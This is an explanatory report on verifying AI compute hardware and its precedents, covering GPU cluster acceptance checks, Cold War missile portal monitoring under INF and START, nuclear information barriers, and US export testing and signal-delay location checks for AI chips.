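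The cluster of 1,152 GPUs in sixteen racks that Supermicro offers as a building block can illustrate the scale of the problem. Suppose each GPU has a 99.5 per cent chance of arriving in working order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is

0.995^1,152 ≈ 0.3%

and the expected number of failures is about six. An acceptance plan that requires every GPU to work on the first day would reject almost every honest delivery. The parties should agree in advance how many failures the buyer will tolerate, how quickly the supplier must replace the units, and how to account for each one.

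### Counting accelerators

The cluster's management software can list 1,152 GPUs in seconds, but the owner controls that software. The verifier gets better evidence by sending a new random number to every GPU and collecting 1,152 signatures, each made with a different key. If the verifier compares those keys with the factory's list and with keys recorded at other sites, the owner can't show the same chips twice under new labels.

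The verifier also needs to know that the GPUs work at their rated performance. It can run an agreed calculation, such as multiplying large matrices, on all of them at once and check both the answers and the speed. Running them together prevents a few fast chips from doing the work of others in turn. Results should cover each GPU separately. A total 2 per cent too low could mean that 23 GPUs contributed nothing or that all 1,152 ran slightly slowly because the cooling water was too warm.

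A buyer counts GPUs to check that it didn't receive fewer than it paid for, while an inspector enforcing a limit may worry that there are more than the limit allows. A thousand valid signatures prove only that there are at least a thousand chips. As with a factory's list of units, the inspector needs outside evidence that none have been left out. On site, that evidence can come from searching the building or measuring the network and power supply.

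### Tracing the network and measuring power

Network software can query each switch for the devices connected to its ports and draw a map of the network. The verifier compares the map with the declared plan, then traces a random sample of cables by hand. Tracing can reveal devices that do not respond to the software's queries, and fibres that leave the hall and could connect the cluster to undeclared machines elsewhere.

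The verifier can test the network's speed with an *all-reduce*, an operation common in training. Every GPU starts with its own array of numbers, and every GPU ends with the sum of all the arrays. In the simplest version, n GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the array to their neighbours. Each GPU sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the array, so the operation takes about

t ≈ 2(n − 1)S / (nB)

where S is the size of the array and B is the speed of each link. With 1,152 GPUs, an 8 GB array and links of 50 GB/s, t is about 0.32 seconds. If the operation takes 0.64 seconds, the network is delivering half its declared speed.

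Real software often uses faster links inside a rack and finishes sooner, so the parties should agree on the test method before setting the pass mark. If an inspector is checking that a network stays *below* a limit, the owner can slow the links for the test and restore them afterwards, so the inspector would have to examine the switches, count the ports and check whether anyone can change their speed in software.

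Power is harder to hide, and a meter on the supply doesn't depend on the GPUs' firmware. If each rack draws 120 kW at full load, roughly the figure for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the sixteen racks should draw 1.92 MW. If the meter shows 2.6 MW during the test, the extra 0.68 MW could supply between five and six more racks. Pumps or storage on the same supply might also explain the difference, so the inspector should measure those separately.

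A meter can't reliably detect small differences in power use. A 2 per cent error in 1.92 MW is about 38 kW, enough to run 23 of the 72 GPUs in a rack. The owner could also switch off hidden machines before the test. Continuous metering makes that less useful because the machines draw power whenever they work, but their consumption can still blend in with normal variation. The inspector can check whether the transformers and cooling equipment have spare capacity. That capacity may be for backup, so it justifies a closer search rather than an accusation.

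### Changes that call for a new check

A cluster starts to change almost as soon as the verifier accepts it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, most of them caused by confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 1,152 GPUs would be interrupted about every two days. Not every fault requires a new part, but repeating the full acceptance test after each repair would leave little time for training.

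The new check should cover only the claims that the change could have affected.

| Change | New check |
|---|---|
| Replace an accelerator | Challenge the new key, run a short performance test, and account for the old unit |
| Replace a server's main board | Obtain a new platform certificate, because the TPM may have changed too |
| Update firmware | Request an attestation; repeat performance tests if the update could change a limit |
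| Rearrange network cables | Map the network again and test the affected links |
| Add a rack | Check the rack as a new delivery, then repeat the network and power tests |
| Move the cluster | Restore custody records and seals, then repeat the site checks |
| Expand power or cooling | Find out what the extra capacity is for |

The owner can report routine changes by a common deadline, but should announce a move before it begins. Once the racks are on a lorry, the inspector can no longer seal them or check that none are missing.

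Old accelerators need as much attention as their replacements. An owner who reports 50 failures, receives 50 new GPUs and keeps the old ones may have gained 50 working chips. The verifier should check each old unit's key if the unit still responds, then ask for the unit back or watch its destruction. If the key no longer works, someone has to examine the silicon, because a sticker is not enough to tell a broken board from a replica.

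## How rival states have verified each other's equipment

Unlike a buyer who doubts a supplier, a state that wants to check a rival's missiles can rarely open the case, take a unit to a laboratory or cancel the contract. The design is secret, the rival controls the site, and no court will settle a dispute. The inspectors may suspect the host of staging what they see, and the host may suspect them of spying.

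From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants. The two countries made this possible by limiting the inspectors to a few narrow questions, such as whether a railcar held a missile longer than a stated length.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The plant was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

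The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart. An official history, republished as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, explains that their first stages, canisters and railcars were physically similar. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was also longer, at 3.07 m compared with 2.87 m for the SS-20's.

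Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not go in. The Soviet team went to a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Magna made no missile that resembled a banned one, but the United States offered the plant for the sake of reciprocity.

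The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what happened when something left the plant:

1. If a shipment was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage, the host declared it before it reached the gate and stated whether it held a missile of at least that size.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle. One that was too small or too light could go.
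3. If a vehicle was big enough but supposedly held no such missile, the host had to prove it.
4. If the host declared a missile, the inspectors measured the canister from outside and could take an image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the stages without taking the missile out.

To tell the two missiles apart, inspectors had to measure the second stage from an image to within about 10 cm, half the difference in length. The image did not have to show how the missile worked. Without the images, the eight openings would have been a weak deterrent. If a plant shipped 80 missiles a year and five were banned, eight random openings would miss all five more than half the time.

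Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo exceeded 3.68 m in length and 1.02 m in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 m in December 1989. An inspector and a host-country escort signed each measurement so that neither side could later dispute it.

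### Staff, money and an X-ray machine

The contractor Hughes Technical Services supplied up to 23 of the 30 people on the American team at Votkinsk, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks, under a $1.8 million contract. Military officers led the team and dealt with Soviet officials. The host built the inspectors' housing and the visiting side paid for it. The housing in Utah was a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. Furniture and equipment for Votkinsk came from the United States, and in January 1989 alone the US Air Force flew ten cargo flights to the nearest large city.

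The inspections also burdened the plants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all employees and senior managers at Hercules, a private company, received training on the treaty and on security before the Soviet inspectors arrived.

The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, the American X-ray system for imaging missiles in their railcars. Inspections began in July 1988, but the system was not ready until January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to its safety and joint operating procedures and to the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, for eight days.

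On 9 March the plant's officials announced they were taking the missile away. The American commander protested, had the railcar photographed and asked for the canister to be opened, which it was. Two more missiles left that day without being scanned. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from Washington and Moscow spent five days at Votkinsk working out changes to the procedures. CargoScan was running by the end of March.

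The Americans had a treaty right to the images from the start but had none for about 20 months. The right was of little use until the host had accepted the machine, its operating manual and its tapes. Inspectors could at least open a canister instead. The quick settlement also depended on both governments wanting the treaty to work, since a host that wanted delay could have found more objections.

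### Counting missiles under START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them, and allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles. The United States was unsure how many of these missiles the Soviet Union had built, because satellites could not watch a factory all the time and had trouble telling which vehicles carried missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, monitors at the factory gate made an accurate count possible.

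American monitors began monitoring under START at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd, in Ukraine, in January 1995. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* reports that monitoring at Pavlograd continued only until the end of May, when the United States and Ukraine agreed to stop it. At Votkinsk, INF and START monitoring overlapped until the INF inspection rights ended in May 2001.

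The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, sets out the gate procedure. At least 30 minutes before a large enough object reached the gate, an escort had to declare it and state in writing the number and type of any missiles. The monitors could read the serial number on the canister and measure its outside at places the escort chose. They then had to let it go and, unlike INF monitors, had no right to X-ray it.

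This loss mattered less than it seems, because START counted any launch canister that had left the factory as containing a missile until the missile had been launched or removed for elimination. A host that declared an empty canister would only use up its own allowance. To cheat, it had to get a missile out undeclared, so the monitors' important work was checking vehicles that were said to hold none. The host had to show that such a vehicle held no missile, but could choose to do so by measuring, weighing or opening it. If that did not settle the matter, a closer check followed.

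Problems arose in practice that the negotiators had not foreseen. For example, railcars sometimes had to leave through the gate just to turn round. The parties eventually agreed that two monitors would accompany the railcar until it came back, and that nobody could unload it on the way.

The treaty's term for the serial number was *unique identifier*. Under the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, it was a production number that the host applied to the missile using its own technology, and nobody could change it afterwards. On new missiles, the host put the number on both the canister and the first stage and supplied data linking the two.

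Numbers that an inspected party applies to its own equipment are nearly useless on servers, but they were more useful on missiles because monitors recorded them at the gate and inspectors could look for them later. A missile found at a base with a number that was not in the database would be evidence of a violation. A cheat could copy a legitimate number onto a hidden missile, but would then have to make sure that inspectors never found both copies. The identifiers therefore made it harder to bring hidden missiles into declared bases, but did not help inspectors find missiles that stayed hidden.

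START also required each side to notify the other when it moved missiles and to follow agreed procedures when destroying them, so that each could track the other's missiles from production to destruction.

### What replaced the gate

Russia's right to monitor a plant in Promontory, Utah, lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the Peacekeeper missile. For the next eight years, only the United States had monitors at the other country's missile plant, in Votkinsk. In October 2009 the two governments signed an agreement on closing the Votkinsk operation, and a US diplomatic cable, Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), includes its text. The monitors left that December as START expired. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Republicans feared the loss would cripple verification, while Democrats blamed it on an earlier understanding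 between the Bush administration and Moscow.

Under New START, in force from February 2011, each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a production plant, with its type and unique identifier. The treaty put no monitors at factories, but the notice allowed the other side to point a satellite at the exit. The treaty also extended identifiers from mobile missiles to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered, and inspectors could read them at bases. In the first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17.

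Whether this was enough depends on what one expected Russia to do. The Congressional Research Service noted that the United States had counted Russian missiles for 15 years, that Russia was building them more slowly than in the 1980s, and that any missiles hidden before START would be ageing without proper maintenance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that advance notice would help the United States track the number of missiles and the rate of production. Paula DeSutter, a former US official in charge of verification, called the treaty's verifiability "very, very low", and the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) quoted her in its own criticism of the treaty.

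The critics had a point, because a notice covers only a missile the host has chosen to declare, while monitors at a gate also see vehicles the host hasn't mentioned and so can check whether its list is complete. After 2009 that check depended on satellites, whose gaps had been the reason for having monitors. But gate monitors see only what leaves one plant after they arrive, so even the monitors at Votkinsk could not detect old stock or a second factory.

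New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 31 January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach for refusing to let them resume, and three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending participation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Identifiers and notices cost less than a resident team, but they stop working just as quickly when the host stops cooperating.

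### When neither side trusts the instrument

CargoScan was contentious partly because an X-ray machine that can measure a missile may also record details that the host wants to keep secret. The same problem affects any instrument that examines secret equipment. The host must be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its readings are accurate. Specialists call these *certification* and *authentication*. The two aims conflict because whoever had the instrument last could have tampered with it. The host may suspect a hidden transmitter in an instrument the inspector brings, and the inspector may suspect that one supplied by the host shows a green light whatever is in front of it.

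The missile treaties used simple procedures to check simple tools. Under the INF protocol, escorts examined the inspectors' equipment every time it entered the country. Between visits, it stayed in tamper-proof containers in a store that neither side could enter alone. When inspectors wanted a photograph, the escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, producing one print for each side. START's equipment annex, the State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, lists the permitted devices down to the tape measures and requires both sides to agree on the cameras' fixed fields of view.

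The annex also lists data authentication devices, which attach a short code to each recording, calculated from the recording and a secret key. Nobody without the key can alter the recording and produce a matching code. If the data travel unencrypted, the host can see everything that leaves the site, and the inspectors can still detect a forgery.

In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, realised that even this left a loophole, because the authentication code could itself carry a hidden message. Suppose sensors report how many of 1,000 silos contain missiles without revealing which ones. Ten bits are enough to identify a silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and they could be hidden in a much longer code that would look random to the host. The host therefore needs to know how the device produces the code as well as see the data.

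For more complex instruments, designers combine several precautions.

| Precaution | What it gives the host | What it gives the inspector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Knowledge of every part that might store or send data | Knowledge of how the result is calculated | The built device may differ from the drawings |
| Random choice among identical copies | Less chance that a bugged copy is the one used | Less chance that a rigged copy is the one used | A flaw that examination can't find may be in every copy |
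| Joint seals between uses | Evidence that nobody added a transmitter | Evidence that nobody changed the program | Only as good as the seals |
| Later examination of unused copies | No exposure of secrets, since these copies never measured anything | A chance to take the device apart | The copy that did the measuring stays with the host |

Suppose the host supplies ten copies. The inspectors choose one at random to use and four to dismantle at home, and assume that they would recognise any tampering. If the host has rigged one copy, it has a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it. If it has rigged two, the chance that the inspectors use one and don't take the other home is

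2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 11%

With three rigged copies the figure falls to about 8 per cent, so the host can never do better than 11 per cent. More copies would lower this further.

The weakness of inspection is that inspectors might not recognise tampering. A modern chip contains billions of transistors, and an alteration to a few of them could be almost impossible to find. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a radiation detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. Its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope, and a chip made in the 1970s is very unlikely to contain a modification meant for a future arms inspection. Such an old processor is suitable for counting radiation, but would be hard to use in an instrument that has to test a modern processor at full speed.

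### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway exercises

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA studied how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, some of which would still be in secret shapes. The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire weapons, so leaking the shapes could have breached the treaty as well as caused embarrassment.

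Their solution was an *information barrier*, a set of hardware and procedures that lets an instrument take all the necessary measurements but display only whether the object passes. A Russian laboratory at Sarov built one such instrument with American help. It checked that the object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had less than 0.1 g of plutonium-240 per gram of plutonium-239, as is typical of weapons material, and that the total plutonium mass was above 2 kg.

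To find the mass, the instrument combines two measurements. Neutrons come mostly from plutonium-240, and gamma rays show the ratio of the two isotopes. Suppose the neutron count indicates 170 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays indicate 6 g of it for every 100 g of plutonium-239. Ignoring rarer isotopes, the total is

170 × 106 / 6 ≈ 3,000 g

A mass this precise could be secret, so the inspectors would see only green lights. To gain confidence in the lights, they could first run the instrument in open mode, with the data visible, on an unclassified sample, and then in secure mode on the secret object.

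The Russian team demonstrated the instrument to American visitors in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. By then, no state had put weapons material under the proposed arrangement. The work showed that an instrument could produce the right answer without displaying the secret, but not that a suspicious inspector would accept one built in the host's laboratory.

The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint project in 2007 to study the same problem between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles for exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a warhead, and British officials played inspectors from a country without such weapons. The "warhead" contained a cobalt-60 source instead of plutonium, so nobody could learn anything dangerous by mistake. The inspectors tracked it through dismantlement with seals, photographs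 and radiation measurements. The two countries also designed an information barrier together.

Because the two sides started from the same drawings, an inspector could ask why a component was there and a host could ask what it might store. However, the partners were allies, and neither stood to gain by cheating. The exercises could test whether the procedures were workable, but they give little evidence of how well they would work against a determined opponent.

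A green light also does not prove that the object came from a warhead, because any plutonium with the right mass and isotopes would pass. Inspectors still need custody records to connect the object in the container to the weapon that the host promised to dismantle.

### Checking a plant before the concrete sets

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards include a form of staged verification. A state that has accepted full safeguards must give the agency design information about each nuclear facility. Inspectors then compare this information with the building, which is called *design information verification*. They also use the information to decide where to put cameras, seals and measuring points.

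The stages matter most at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. The solution flows through many pipes, and one undeclared pipe could carry plutonium past the measuring points. The pipes run through concrete cells that become too radioactive to enter once the plant starts operating, so inspectors have to check the pipes during construction. At the Rokkasho plant in Japan, they used laser scanners to record the 3D positions of pipes and vessels. A later scan of the same cell can reveal a change that a person with a drawing would miss.

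Inspectors can also check the design against the process it serves. If the declared tanks and pipes are far larger than the declared output needs, inspectors can ask why before concrete covers the equipment.

All this depends on inspectors learning early enough that the plant exists. The older rule required states to supply design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when most of the pipes would already be out of sight. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA's board asked states to supply the information as soon as they decide to build. Iran accepted this rule in 2003, announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old one, and in September 2009 told the agency about an enrichment plant already under construction near Qom. The IAEA's position is that a state can't drop the rule on its own.

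### Reactors in return for compliance

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which used the delivery of equipment as leverage. North Korea would freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could supply it with plutonium, and the IAEA would monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors with a total output of about 2,000 MW by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

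The order of the later steps mattered most, as it does with microreactors that ship with their control elements bolted down. The consortium would first complete a significant portion of the project, including the building for the first reactor and its turbines. North Korea then had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it received key nuclear components. That included letting the IAEA determine whether its original declaration of nuclear material was accurate and complete. The agency had doubted the declaration since 1992 because its measurements suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted.

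The project ran years late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. At that point the key components were due in about 2005. The IAEA expected its checks to take three to four years, so they should already have begun, but North Korea hadn't agreed to start them. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium abandoned the reactors in 2006 with about a third of the work done, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

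The condition held in the narrowest sense, since no key nuclear component ever reached North Korea. The freeze also kept the known plutonium plants idle for eight years. But withholding a component only prevents misuse of that component. It could not stop enrichment at another site, and it worked as an incentive only as long as North Korea believed that the reactors would come. Each year of delay made that harder to believe and gave North Korea grounds to claim that the other side had broken the bargain first. The hardest check was also scheduled near the end, so both sides went years without finding out whether it would succeed.

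### Where these methods worked

Gate monitoring had the best record, but conditions were unusually favourable because there were very few gates. The INF Treaty allowed monitoring at one plant on each side, and START allowed it at two in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States. Governments can afford a team of 30 with contractors, housing and its own supply flights at that scale, but few would pay for one at each of hundreds of sites.

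The objects were also large and easy to count. Each missile moved in its own canister on a special railcar, and a difference of 20 cm was enough to tell a legal one from a banned one. Inspectors could check most traffic by eye or with a tape measure, so the host could keep its factory running without showing them what went on inside.

Reciprocity gave each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. Soviet officials often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, with the American commanders at Votkinsk, who flew to Magna to see for themselves. After American missile production stopped, Russia still hosted inspectors but could not send any, and the arrangement did not continue after the treaty that required it ended. A new agreement could offer something other than matching inspections in return, but the Agreed Framework shows the risk of promises that take a decade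 to deliver.

Size may be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. At Magna, inspectors could ignore any container shorter than 3.25 m. Under that rule, a lorry-load of boxed AI accelerators would pass through the gate uninspected.

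## Export rules that check AI chips before and after shipment

Computers are much smaller than missiles, and the same machine can serve a weather office or a weapons laboratory. Since the Cold War, US officials have tried to control where powerful computers go, first through conditions on individual machines and now through laboratory tests of AI chips.

### Supercomputers and the visits of the 1990s

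In the 1980s, a US licence to export a supercomputer could come with a safeguards plan. The plan could limit who entered the computer room and require records of every program that ran. The supplier might also have to keep staff on site to check those records. When India wanted a Cray computer to forecast the monsoon, for example, the United States refused to sell the model India had asked for, then supplied a less powerful one on condition that India accept controls on its use. Such plans were practical because there were few buyers, and such large machines needed resident engineers anyway.

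By the mid-1990s much smaller machines were just as fast. The United States let companies sell many of them to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence, and left the companies to find out whether the buyers were civilian. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian use turned up at a military institute in Changsha, China.

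Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to any of about 50 countries. The Commerce Department then had to verify each of these computers after delivery. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the verification visits in 1998. It found them useful for detecting and deterring physical diversion, since officials could confirm that a computer was in the declared building. But it also found that the visits, as normally conducted, did not verify how the computer was used.

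The visits also needed the host's consent. China allowed none until June 1998, and the arrangement it then accepted gave it a large say in whether and when each visit took place.

The 2,000 MTOPS threshold was soon outdated. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as too powerful to export freely. The government raised the threshold repeatedly because officials would otherwise have had to inspect ordinary office computers around the world.

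### What the H200 rule requires

Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has required some AI chips to be tested before shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports from the United States to China and Macau. BIS, which runs the department's export controls, used to refuse these exports by default. It now considers them case by case if the chip is already on sale in the United States, falls below two performance limits and meets other conditions.

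One limit is a *total processing performance* (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The other limit is a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The makers' published specifications list these figures for the H200, AMD's MI325X (which the rule also names), and NVIDIA's next-generation B200.

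| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6,500 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 36,000 | up to 8,000 GB/s |

An exporter goes through these steps:

1. It applies for a licence and states the chip's specifications, explaining any change since the model's launch. It also describes the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and lists intended remote users in China, Russia and several other places.
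2. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the licence.
3. The exporter gives BIS the name and US address of an independent testing laboratory.
4. The laboratory reviews every shipment. It must confirm that the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and the speed of the chip's links to other devices are no higher than the application states.
5. The laboratory certifies the result to the exporter, which submits the certificate to BIS. Only then may the shipment leave.

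For each chip model, the total TPP that an exporter ships to China and Macau also may not exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, or from any other country on a US list of arms-embargoed destinations, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason. An exporter that uses that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another.

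The threat of revocation partly offsets the usual weakness of paid testers. The rule's introduction describes such laboratories as free of any ties to manufacturers or suppliers, but the binding criteria are narrower and don't clearly exclude a laboratory that earns most of its income from other work for the same exporter. BIS receives the certificate from the exporter, so it should ask the laboratory to confirm each one. This check would have exposed the forged certificates in South Korea.

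The testing requirement applies to each shipment, although some press accounts, including *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), have described an inspection of each chip. The rule's introduction allows the laboratory to test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip, and the laboratory, rather than the exporter, chooses the sample. But the rule sets no sample size, test method or number of failures that would stop a shipment.

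Testing in the United States also has a purpose unrelated to verification. Routing the chips from Taiwan through a US laboratory lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

### What the laboratory can find out

A small sample is good evidence about the design of a mass-produced chip. If NVIDIA had secretly made every H200 in a shipment too powerful, the first few tests should reveal it. The sample is much weaker evidence that nobody has hidden a few B200s among 10,000 H200s. Even if 100 were hidden, it would again take 294 tests to be fairly sure of finding at least one.

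A test program can understate a chip's TPP, because TPP is a theoretical peak and real programs usually run more slowly. If the program reaches 80 per cent of the peak, a chip with a TPP of 25,000 would score 20,000 and seem to comply. The laboratory therefore has to calculate the peak from the number of arithmetic units and their highest clock speed, and check that nobody can raise either one later. A maker could bring a stronger chip under the limit by switching off some of its units in software, and a buyer might be able to switch them back on. The work may also need to be precise, since the MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit.

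BIS would probably learn little about the H200 even from a perfect result. Customers had used the chip for more than a year before the rule, and its specifications were public. NVIDIA would also risk its whole export business by mislabelling a shipment. The greater dangers come after shipment, when a buyer might resell the chips or let a military laboratory use them.

The test can't show where the chip will be in a year or who will use it. The rule requires the exporter and the buyer to make promises on these points, but it doesn't require seals on the crates or a list of the serial numbers of the chips that left the laboratory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, verifying intended use inside China is very difficult, partly because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

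The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the four quantities listed in the rule all concern performance. A laboratory that confirmed all four would have no reason to open the chip and look for an undeclared circuit, or to examine its firmware for a hidden command. China has also worried about hidden functions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors.

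### What happened to the shipments

The rule applied to few exports at first. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that his statement covered both Hong Kong and the mainland.

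Chinese buyers needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington. The United States had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was restricting H200 imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and approved them case by case. James reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August. Each company's US licence was understood to allow up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

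On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". The Hopper generation includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue, but did not disclose how much came from the H200.

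Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with the sales, because if all $2.4 billion had come from those chips, they would have sold for $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Some may have been counted in other quarters or not yet counted as sales, or the figure may be wrong. If the figure is right, several hundred thousand controlled chips were in storage, where signal-based location checks don't work.

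Neither BIS nor NVIDIA appears to have published a laboratory's name, sample sizes or results. The shipments show that some chips cleared the procedure, but outsiders can't tell whether any shipment failed or how thoroughly the laboratory tested the chips.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

It is easier to check remotely where a chip is than how it is used. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) prefers locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to respond to a message, rather than by satellite positioning. IAPS says that data centres often block satellite signals and that a cheat can fake them with equipment costing about $200.

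A trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number to sign and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Because the message has to go both ways, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

d ≤ 100 km × t

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, after subtracting the time the chip takes to sign.

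Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply in 3 ms. The chip must be within 300 km, so it could be in southern Malaysia but not in China. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 ms. If the reply takes 40 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, including Hong Kong or Singapore itself, if the network there is slow.

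A short delay can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a long delay can't prove that it is far away, because the owner may have added delay on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point and also shows that precision depends heavily on having honest landmarks nearby. In its tests, the method placed one GPU to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 km where the nearest was farther off. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for such methods in general.

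Misjudging the signing time also causes errors. If the verifier subtracts 5 ms but the chip takes only 1 ms to sign, the chip could be 400 km farther away than it seems. The assumed signal speed matters too. IAPS warns that a cheat could make a chip look closer than it is by leasing "dark fibre", a private cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. This would fool a verifier who converts delays to distances using typical internet speeds, but not one who uses the 100 km rule, which already assumes a direct cable with no congestion. However, radio links and special fibres can carry signals up to 50% faster than the rule assumes, so a strict verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond.

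Someone who extracts the private key from a chip could use a machine in Singapore to answer location checks while the chip runs in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A cheat might also take over a landmark and have it report false times.

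Many smugglers would find it simpler never to connect the chips to a landmark. The chips can still train a model together on a private network. The verifier would then know only that the chips had failed to respond, which can also happen when chips are broken, in storage or switched off. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips that had not been smuggled failed to respond for such reasons, the verifier would have 1,000 cases to explain. A missing response is useful only if somebody knows where every chip should be and has the authority to ask its owner about it.

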